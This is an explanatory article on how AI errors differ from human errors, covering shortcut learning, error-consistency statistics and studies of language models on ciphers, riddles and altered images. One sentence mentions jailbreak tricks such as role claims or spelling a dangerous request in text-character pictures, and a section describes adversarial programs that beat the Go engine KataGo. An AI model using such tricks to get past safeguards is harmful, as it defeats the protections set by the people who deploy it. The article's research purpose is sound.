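# How AI failures differ from human failures, and how to tell when a model solves a task differently from people

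## What it means to fail like a human and to fail predictably

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can get the same score on a task but get different questions wrong. Researchers studying this difference draw on cognitive science, machine learning and the study of accidents. They ask whether a machine's errors resemble human errors, and whether anyone can predict where it will err before relying on it. Errors can be humanlike without being predictable, and vice versa, although the two properties are easy to confuse.

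To tell whether a system fails like a human or fails predictably, we need to know which inputs it gets wrong, but accuracy measures only the share it gets right. Two systems that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may miss the same ten questions or have no errors in common. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) makes this point about image recognition, where many different sets of misread pictures produce the same average accuracy.

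Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, consider large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) as second readers of clinicians' diagnoses. Two such models can both be 90% accurate, but if one fails on exactly the cases the clinicians get wrong and the other catches those errors, only the second protects patients.

Systems with the same average score can also differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5%. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can roughly predict how the trip will go. System B's failures depend on fog. Predicting failures for C and D requires considering both factors together, while those of E and F follow no simple rule, and perhaps no rule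 at all. A buyer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer A to F.

### The basic terms

A *solution strategy* is the information a system uses and the steps it takes to get from a task to an answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguish it from a decision rule, which is only the mapping from inputs to outputs. Their example is a pair of sorting programs. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger on the other, and repeats this on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The same sorted list comes out of both, so identical outputs do not establish identical strategies. The inference works better in the other direction: if two systems agree on which inputs they get wrong no more often than chance would produce, Geirhos and his co-authors conclude that their strategies differ.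 (Random lapses can also break up the agreement, so the conclusion needs care with noisy systems, people included.)

A *failure mode* is a recurring way of going wrong, described by the inputs that trigger it and the error that results. For example, a model might drop the last digit of any number longer than twelve digits. A single wrong answer on a test is not a failure mode. Some failure modes come from a shortcut, a cue that happens to predict the right answer in the training data.

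A *human-like error* is an error that people also tend to make on the same input. The definition requires the same input because errors with the same name can otherwise have little in common. For example, doctors sometimes fixate on a first impression, which psychologists call anchoring. Language models anchor too, plausibly because of what a prompt contains and in what order. Amoei and colleagues point out that the shared label does not prove that doctors and models err on the same cases.

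People and models can fail on the same case but make different errors. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people and models had to recall strings of digits, and when both failed on the same string, they often made different types of mistakes. Of the models' wrong answers, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of the people's. A stricter test therefore compares the wrong answers themselves. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 multiple-choice questions from school subjects to test whether a model that answers wrongly picks the wrong option that most students pick.

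A *foreseeable failure* is one that a person, a program or the model itself can predict before anyone relies on the answer, whether or not people would fail in the same case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. Being able to explain it afterwards does not make it foreseeable. Foreseeability also differs from reliability, which concerns whether a system fails at all. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary for work on autonomous systems, distinguishes the two terms because a system can fail predictably.

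### Marr's three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it does addition, which is why the order of the items does not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and carries digits, and the implementation level covers whether it uses gears or circuits.

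Solution strategies belong to the algorithmic level, which describes the steps a system takes to solve a task. A brain and a neural network differ in implementation, but we can't infer from that difference alone whether they take the same steps. We also can't infer a language model's steps from its design, because the model learns them in training.

The computational level can still yield forecasts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the task developers train these models to do, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fits this forecast. It counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but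 only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. On a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

### Two separate properties

Human-likeness and foreseeability combine in all four ways:

| | Foreseeable | Hard to foresee one by one |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | A reader takes "The horse raced past the barn fell" to end at "barn" and stumbles on the last word | A tired clerk swaps two letters somewhere in an afternoon's typing |
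| **Unlike people** | A program gives a wrong answer for every number longer than twelve digits | A chatbot gives sound cooking advice all day and then recommends glue on a pizza |

The horse sentence is a garden-path sentence, meaning that its opening leads readers to an interpretation that the ending rules out. The horse that fell is the one that someone raced past the barn. Psycholinguists can construct such sentences deliberately, so they know in advance where readers will stumble. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested language models on seven structures that are hard for people and found that the models, like people, did poorly on the garden-path ones. On the other structures, stronger models outperformed people. The errors looked most human in models that were neither very weak nor very strong, so a finding of human-likeness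 applies to a particular model at its level of ability, and a successor may resemble people less simply because it is more capable.

Errors in logic can also be both human-like and predictable. People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and Ku and colleagues cite evidence that language models share this bias. Anyone who knows about the bias can identify beforehand which arguments a model is more likely to misjudge.

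The clerk's cell needs more care, because fatigue is a well-known and predictable cause of error. In *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting* (De Jong, Jolij and colleagues, 2018), 24 young and 24 middle-aged adults spent two hours on typing and mouse tasks. The share of mistyped words rose from 1.8% to 2.7% among the young and stayed at 2.5% among the middle-aged. A supervisor could use these figures to forecast an error rate for at least some clerks, but not to predict which of the next hundred words will be wrong. Reason (2000) makes a similar distinction in *Human error*, a short paper on accidents in medicine. Decisions by designers and senior managers create latent conditions in a system, which can lead to fatigue, time pressure or understaffing in the workplace. People can identify and fix latent conditions before anything happens, but the specific form of a slip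 is often hard to foresee.

A forecast of errors can be about their rate or about a single case. A manager can use the rate to decide how many proofreaders to hire, but needs a forecast about a particular answer to hold it back before it does harm.

Models also make clerical slips. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, describes an answer by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in which part of a figure sits one cell too far to the right, an error people also make after moving or rotating a pattern. In another puzzle, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 got three cells wrong in a way that resembles a person's stray clicks. The examples are hand-picked, and the paper treats its readings of them as hypotheses, but they suggest that a model can understand a puzzle's rule and still apply it incorrectly.

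The invented twelve-digit program shows most plainly that a failure can be unlike a human's and still be predictable. No person is flawless up to twelve digits and hopeless at thirteen, but a user who knows the limit can predict when the program will fail. GPT-4's counting is a similar, real case. The model is much worse at counting 29 letters than 30. Few people would show such a large difference, and few users would guess that the model does, but a researcher who reasons from the training objective can guess it. Whether a failure is predictable therefore depends on who is forecasting and what they know.

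### Schneier and Sanders's argument

The best-known case for treating AI errors as alien is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. The essay begins with regularities in human error. Mistakes cluster by topic, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also often admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who is bad at calculus is likely to answer "I don't know" to a calculus question.

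Over millennia, the essay continues, societies have developed safeguards against the mistakes people commonly make. Casinos rotate dealers because their attention flags. Hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery and count the instruments. Double-entry bookkeeping, copyediting and appeal courts are also safeguards of this kind. They all work because people knew roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect.

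On this account, language models' errors lack the regularities of human errors. They occur at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to state that cabbages eat goats. Models sound equally confident when they are right and when they are absurdly wrong. A business that uses one to analyze profitability has to worry that, partway through, it will make a basic error about what money is.

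Schneier and Sanders offer two remedies. Developers could make models' mistakes more human-like, for instance by extending reinforcement learning with human feedback (training that rewards answers that human raters approve) so that it penalises unintelligible mistakes more heavily. Existing safeguards against human error would then apply. Or engineers could build new safeguards for the errors that models actually make. For example, they could ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, a method that human experts would not tolerate.

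The first remedy tries to make a model's failures foreseeable by making them human-like, and the table above gives two reasons to doubt this approach. The clerk's slips are human-like but still hard to catch one by one, and the twelve-digit program's failures are easy to guard against even though they don't resemble a person's. When a model checks a person's work, more human-like mistakes also mean more mistakes that both of them miss. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to test for this before they adopt a tool. The remedy looks better when a person checks the model's work, because the checker then at least knows what to look for.

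The essay also acknowledges that some AI failures resemble human ones. Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer, but rewording a survey question changes people's answers too. Models favour words that were common in their training data, which may resemble the human habit of saying the first thing that comes to mind. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming to be someone else or to be joking, would also work on a person. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of text characters, would fool nobody. The essay therefore claims a difference of degree, since people also make incomprehensible mistakes, but rarely.

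The recommendation to confine AI to suitable decisions rests on several factual claims about people and the models of early 2025. Researchers can check these claims, though no experiment could refute the recommendation itself.

GPT-4's counting errors cluster heavily by how rare the answer is, contrary to the claim that errors do not cluster. Hardly anyone would think to check for that, so errors may seem random only because observers miss the pattern. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also found a pattern in errors. Across 46 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the errors and successes on everyday reasoning problems were remarkably consistent from model to model and similar to people's, which would not happen if errors were random. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) likewise found that models' errors on grid puzzles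 fall into much the same mix of categories as people's, though order effects are weaker and less consistent in models. This finding calls for some caution because a language model sorted the errors into categories.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) supports the essay's point about inconsistency. The study compared code that human experts and a leading language model wrote for a data analysis. The experts did better on average and varied less. The study covers only one task and one model, but it measures the variation directly, which many benchmarks do not.

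The claim about confidence is partly a claim about people, and that part is also uncertain. *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* (de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues, 2020), which tracked office workers' typing for six weeks, cites earlier research showing that employees are poor at noticing when they can no longer perform adequately. People usually know if they have never learned calculus, but they may not notice when they are too tired to proofread. A fair comparison would set a model's stated confidence against how well people actually recognize both their lapses and the gaps in their knowledge.

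The proposal to ask the same question repeatedly assumes that a model's errors change from one attempt to the next, because combining answers removes only those errors. A model that answers 30 whenever the count is 29 will give the same wrong answer to all ten versions of the question, and that agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the answer is right.

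## How a different way of solving a task leads to different failures

GPT-4 tends to answer 30 when asked to count a list of 29 letters. The same tendency gives the right answer when the list has 30 letters, so a test containing only lists of 30 would never expose it. Many differences between models and people have this form. The model learns a rule that gives the same answers as the human rule on most inputs, and the answers differ only when the cues behind the two rules point to different answers.

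### Why training data do not settle the rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain the mechanism with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and nothing in the training pictures favors one rule over the others.

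The usual test gives the network no reason to learn shape rather than position either. Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the rest, so the test pictures contain the same regularities as the training pictures. The network passed that test but did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer matched the label, which showed that it had learned position. People typically sort such pictures by shape, but nothing in the data identifies shape as the intended basis for sorting.

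Which rule a network learns depends on what is easy for that network, not on what people find easy. Geirhos and colleagues name four influences. The first is architecture. Their network connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer, so it could use position directly. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which would have ruled out this shortcut. The second is the training data, which determine which cues are available. The third is the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), which in its usual form encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple cue that works. The fourth is the optimisation method, and the standard methods favour simple functions.

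The same thing happens outside toy problems. One network learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital predicted the diagnosis fairly well. A radiologist might miss a faint shadow on a lung, but would not start missing pneumonia because the scan came from a different hospital.

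Collecting more data does not reliably remove such shortcuts, because many of them reflect real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so most photographs added to a collection of cow pictures will also show grass. Animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, but rats have poor colour vision, and these were smelling the paint.

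A network can match people on one set of problems without learning the rule people use. In 2023, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that their network learned small artificial languages as systematically as people do. Some made-up words stood for coloured discs, and others were instructions, such as to repeat a disc three times. No instruction in the training languages could produce more than eight discs, so they could include an instruction to repeat something five times but not nine. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that the network did poorly on rules even slightly outside its training. It also behaved unsystematically on many problems within that range, so a good average can hide failures on ordinary inputs too.

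### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a person and a model sort pictures into cats and dogs, with equal numbers of each. The person relies on shape and the model relies on texture, as some image models did in experiments where the two cues conflicted. Each cue indicates the right animal in 98% of pictures, and the two cues are wrong independently of each other.

The person and the model each make 20 errors on 1,000 ordinary pictures, so their scores are identical. If their errors are independent, the probability that both err on a given picture is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and they share 0.4 errors on average. Exactly one of them errs on about 39 pictures, so they give different answers on those and agree on the other 961 or so.

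If texture no longer correlates with the label, perhaps because the pictures are pencil drawings with arbitrary shading, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the person's stays at 98%. The model would do even worse if someone edited the photographs so that texture matched the wrong animal as often as it used to match the right one.

| 1,000 pictures | Person's errors | Model's errors | Errors on the same picture |
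|---|---|---|---|
| Texture tracks the label | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Texture is unrelated to the label | 20 | 500 | 10 |
| Texture points to the wrong label | 20 | 980 | 19.6 |

The number of shared errors rises down the table although neither strategy has changed. The model gets more pictures wrong overall, so it gets more of the person's missed pictures wrong too. A fair measure of overlap therefore has to correct for accuracy, as Cohen's kappa does.

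In the middle row, the model is still following texture, so anyone who knows this can predict its answers, including the wrong ones, from a drawing's shading. The errors look random to someone who sees only the model's score.

The weakest assumption here is that the errors are independent. A blurred photograph hides both shape and texture, so real people and models will usually share more than 0.4 errors in 1,000 pictures, even if their strategies differ.

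### Language models and improbable answers

In language models, the probability of a piece of text can act as a cue. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived this from the models' training in next-word prediction. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. When someone decodes a cipher, only one message fits, so the first factor is zero for every other candidate and the second should not matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will treat several messages as possible and favour the more common ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it computed these two factors, not that it does compute them.

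They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. In the cipher task, the models had to shift each letter back 13 places in the alphabet. The correct answers came from three sets of 100 sentences. The likely sentences came from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made a less likely set by swapping in odd but grammatical words, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of those sentences to make the least likely set. The decoding procedure is the same for all three sets, but GPT-4 scored 51% on the likely sentences and 13% on the least likely, as described earlier. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% to 53%.

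The wrong answers are better evidence of the strategy than the scores. In another test, the researchers changed one word in likely sentences. One sentence then said that a bridge belonged to "their owl", which GPT-4 decoded as "their own". It also turned a plan to collaborate with otters into one to collaborate with others. Both models produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of ten places, which is rare in online text, GPT-4's answers were often well-known sayings that had little to do with the input, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts this, because the general probability of an answer matters more when a model has learned less about how the input constrains the answer.

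Rare tasks were harder too, even when they were no more complex than common ones. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Its accuracy on numbers was 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which suggests that sorting backwards is not harder in itself. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while the two orders for numbers appeared about equally often.

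These scores are now out of date. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. It did much better, especially on the rare tasks, with 99.9% accuracy on second-letter acronyms. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and its hidden working was longer when the answer was improbable. The difference between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Some of the apparent improvement was therefore a ceiling effect, since a test on which a model gets everything right can't show which tasks are harder for it.

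In a newer experiment, reported in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Each model clearly preferred some shifts, even though the strings gave no evidence for one over another, and the preferences differed from model to model. The experiment tested only small models.

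### Familiar problems with altered details

Larger models released in 2026 still give familiar answers to altered problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

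Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The models and people had opposite weaknesses even though their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people. Looking for a trick that was not there caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles.

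Memory seems to explain part of the result. Given the first 40% of a genuine riddle, some models continued it almost word for word in up to 43% of cases. The better models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically sound, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one, but they argue that the models still fail to check whether the problem in front of them needs a trick. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading when it should have.

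Probability puzzles show a similar pattern. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should stay, but several models still recommended switching. When the researchers disguised classic puzzles without changing their mathematics, performance fell by more than 20% on average. Models that did not write out their reasoning did worst.

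*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models that take both images and text on 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The models counted correctly in 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these figures are based on majority votes of 25 people per image, which hide individual mistakes.

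The altered images resemble the case in the last row of the table above, where the model's usual cue points to the wrong answer. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the normal count for that animal or object. A forecaster who knows about this bias can therefore often predict both that a model will fail and which wrong answer it will give. Models gave the normal count more often when a part was missing (around two thirds of images) than when there were extra parts (no more than about a third).

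To find out what makes models give the normal count, Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 percentage points, so recognising the animal causes at least some of the errors. Warning the models that the images might be edited raised accuracy by the same amount, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points. None of these changes came close to closing the gap with people, so more reasoning may help less when the problem is how a model uses an image.

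### A blind spot in superhuman Go

Models can have blind spots of this kind without learning from human text. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, learned mainly by playing against itself. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, trained specifically to beat KataGo. It wins by surrounding and capturing a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop.

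The attack worked even when KataGo made up to ten million search visits per move (a visit is roughly one look at a possible continuation), so the weakness does not come from too little looking ahead. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the technique and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, which suggests that the programs' weakness has a common cause. One plausible explanation is that such loops rarely decide games between strong programs, so a program whose method for judging whether a group is safe fails on loops would lose few training games because of it.

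KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated attacker then won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers added positions from this attack too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which was searching much more deeply. This attacker's loops were larger and more oblong than the original ones.

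These win rates are lower than the first attack's rate against the unrepaired program, so the extra training probably narrowed the weakness. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular loops without learning what they have in common. People can easily play all of these positions correctly. The failure in versions up to May 2024 was therefore unlike a human's, but anyone who knew about the loops could have foreseen it. Later versions may have fixed the weakness.

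### Errors that models learn from people

Models also reproduce many human errors, and the same mechanism can explain why. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. If we replace "roses" with "cats", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. People and language models may both accept the version about roses because they share the bias, mentioned earlier, of judging an argument by its conclusion.

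A model trained on human text can come to make this error in at least two ways. First, people say "roses are flowers" far more often than they deny it, so a model that favours probable text will tend to accept the argument. Second, the training text contains people's own bad reasoning, which the model can learn. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces models' cognitive biases to their training text, their architecture and later training on human ratings. The raters have biases too, and training a model to please them can amplify those biases. This is a further problem for Schneier and Sanders's proposal to use human feedback to make models' mistakes more human-like, because the feedback might replace some strange errors with familiar prejudices.

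Most of the studies the survey draws on for these biases are from before 2026, so they are weak evidence of how strongly the newest models show them. The survey also describes failures in which models lack a skill that people have. For example, earlier information disrupts people's recall of later updates, but it disrupts models' recall much more.

A model's error is human-like if the cue that misleads the model also misleads people on the same input. A preference for probable text produces a human-like error in the argument about roses, because people are also swayed by what they already believe. The same preference produces a strange error when GPT-4 counts 29 letters as 30, because people can count the letters, and how common the number 30 is doesn't affect that procedure. Training on human text makes a model more likely to use the same cues as people but doesn't guarantee it, because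 the text also contains regularities that people never use to solve the task.

The misleading cue also has less influence on a model that can apply a procedure reliably, as o1-preview's better results on rare tasks suggest. People make the error about roses partly because checking the form of an argument takes effort and the conclusion gives them no reason to check. Someone who checks the form, perhaps by trying the same argument with cats, avoids the mistake. A model that has learned to make this check could avoid it too, and its answers would then look less human because they were better.

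A shared bias can also have different causes in people and models, so it may not appear on the same inputs. For example, the order of information affects both. In language models, some of this effect comes from a design that processes each word using the words before it but not those after it. Song and colleagues cite evidence that this design produces order effects regardless of the training data. A person can reread the first sentence after reading the last, so rearranging a prompt may change a model's answer in cases where it would not change a person's.

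## Measuring whether a model and people err on the same inputs

The cat and dog example showed why a measure of shared errors has to correct for accuracy. The most widely used measure that does so is *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in *Beyond accuracy*. It takes Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to check how far two raters agree, and applies it to a record of right and wrong answers. (Researchers have since adapted it to compare language models with one another.)

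### Calculating error consistency

Two systems answer the same inputs, and a researcher marks each answer right or wrong. *Observed agreement* is the share of inputs that both get right or both get wrong. *Expected agreement* is the share on which they would agree if they had the same accuracies but independent errors. If one system has accuracy p and the other q, both are right by chance with probability p × q and both are wrong with probability (1 − p) × (1 − q), so

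expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Error consistency is then

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 if the two systems fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. It is negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. Kappa is 0 in all three rows of the cat and dog table because the errors there were assumed to be independent.

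Suppose a person and a model each classify 200 images, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| **Person wrong** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The model and the person are both right on 145 of the 200 images and both wrong on 15, so their observed agreement is 160/200 = 0.80. Their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.85, which gives an expected agreement of 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.31.

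The 80% agreement comes mostly from both being good at the task. They would agree on about 142 of the 200 images by chance, and they actually agree on 160, which is 18 more out of a possible 58. They also share 15 errors, compared with the six expected by chance.

The highest kappa this pair could have reached is about 0.83, rather than 1. The model gets ten more images right than the person, so they must disagree on at least ten of the 200. Observed agreement therefore cannot exceed 0.95, which limits kappa to 0.24/0.29. In general, observed agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. Kappa also cannot fall below about −0.21, because both must be right on at least 130 images (160 + 170 − 200).

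Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an intuitive way to interpret kappa. They suppose that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. They don't claim that models actually do this.

If the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of copied results. If they differ, kappa is that share multiplied by 2p(1 − p) / (1 − expected agreement), where p is the accuracy of the one being copied. In the example, this factor is 0.32/0.29, or about 1.10, so a kappa of 0.31 corresponds to a model that copies the person on 28% of the images. If the person copied the model instead, the share would be 35%. The factor equals 1 when the one being copied is right half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend using tasks that people get right about half the time to read kappa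 as the share of copied results.

### The first comparisons of people and networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. The measure depends on errors, so most of the pictures were altered. In one set of 1,280 pictures, each had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, and the shape counted as the right answer. One smaller set contained 160 line drawings, and another contained 160 silhouettes. Ten people took part in each experiment.

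On the pictures with conflicting cues, the average kappa was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks agreed much more with one another. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. CORnet-S scored very well on a benchmark of similarity to the brain, yet its kappa with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Among the sixteen networks, the pair with the highest kappa, 0.793, had 18 and 121 layers.

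The contrast between 0.331 and 0.068 is less informative because much of it reflects a difference in accuracy. People averaged 77.5% on these pictures and ResNet-50 scored 18%, and accuracies that far apart limit kappa to about 0.12. ResNet-50's 0.068 is therefore more than half of the highest value it could have reached. The comparison between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S does not have this problem, because both scored 18%.

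Agreement between networks and people was higher on silhouettes, where their accuracies were also closer. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs agreed more with people on the silhouettes, but less on the photographs. People and networks were about equally accurate on the photographs, at around 96%, so there were few errors to compare, and only two people took part in that experiment.

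A follow-up paper, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered picture, usually with four to six people per experiment. People again agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. The model closest to people was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures paired with captions. A vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how to combine information across them.

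### How much of the difference is noise

The example's kappa of 0.31, like any kappa, is uncertain because a different selection of images would have given a different value. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. In the example, a researcher would draw 200 images at random from the original 200, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher would then recalculate kappa, and repeat both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

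These intervals are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. For the 200 images in the example, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.15 to 0.47, so a second model with a kappa of 0.40 might not agree with the person any more than the first does.

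Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the 2021 results and still found that people agree more with each other than with models, but they could not confirm many of the differences between models. Each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, although the overall order was fairly stable. The same data feed into Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain. The CLIP-trained vision transformer remained first in that ranking, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Brain-Score does not store individual answers, so its intervals were estimated using assumptions about the models' accuracies.

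Bootstrapping does not remove the effect of unequal accuracies. In the 2021 data, pairs of people had more similar accuracies than pairs of a person and a model, so we would expect pairs of people to have higher kappas regardless of which images they found hard. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, but some of it may come from these differences in accuracy.

For new experiments, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Kappa would be easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

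### What to expect from two people

Researchers judge a model's agreement with people against the *human-human baseline*, which is the agreement between people's errors on the same inputs. This baseline is not close to perfect agreement, so a kappa of 0.31 between a model and a person is not necessarily low.

Part of the disagreement between people is noise. In *Decision-margin consistency*, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) showed line drawings to 45 people, who saw each picture twice. The average kappa between two people was 0.31, but the kappa between a person's own first and second answers was only 0.54. Someone who sees a picture for a twentieth of a second may recognise it once and miss it the next time, so even a perfect copy of that person's visual system would have a kappa well below 1 with them.

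Averaging many answers removes much of this noise. Across all participants, each picture's share of correct first answers correlated at 0.94 with its share of correct second answers, so people as a group reliably find some pictures harder than others. Alvarez and Konkle therefore propose comparing how hard each picture is for people and for a network. They use the share of correct answers for people and, for a network, the margin by which its score for the right category exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. They then correlate these values across pictures.

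On the 2020 data, this raised agreement between people above agreement between networks, which had previously been higher. Agreement between people and networks rose only slightly, so the gap was, if anything, larger than kappa had indicated. However, the human figure compares group averages, and averaging removes lasting differences between individuals as well as momentary noise, so the figure measures how similar groups of people are rather than how similar any two people are.

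When two people are compared, lapses by either one reduce their agreement, but when a person is compared with a network that always gives the same answer to the same picture, only the person's lapses reduce it. A network that found exactly the same pictures hard as people do could therefore agree with a person more than another person would, so the human-to-human baseline is not a strict upper limit. A network that falls below the baseline does so despite this advantage.

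### Comparing the wrong answers

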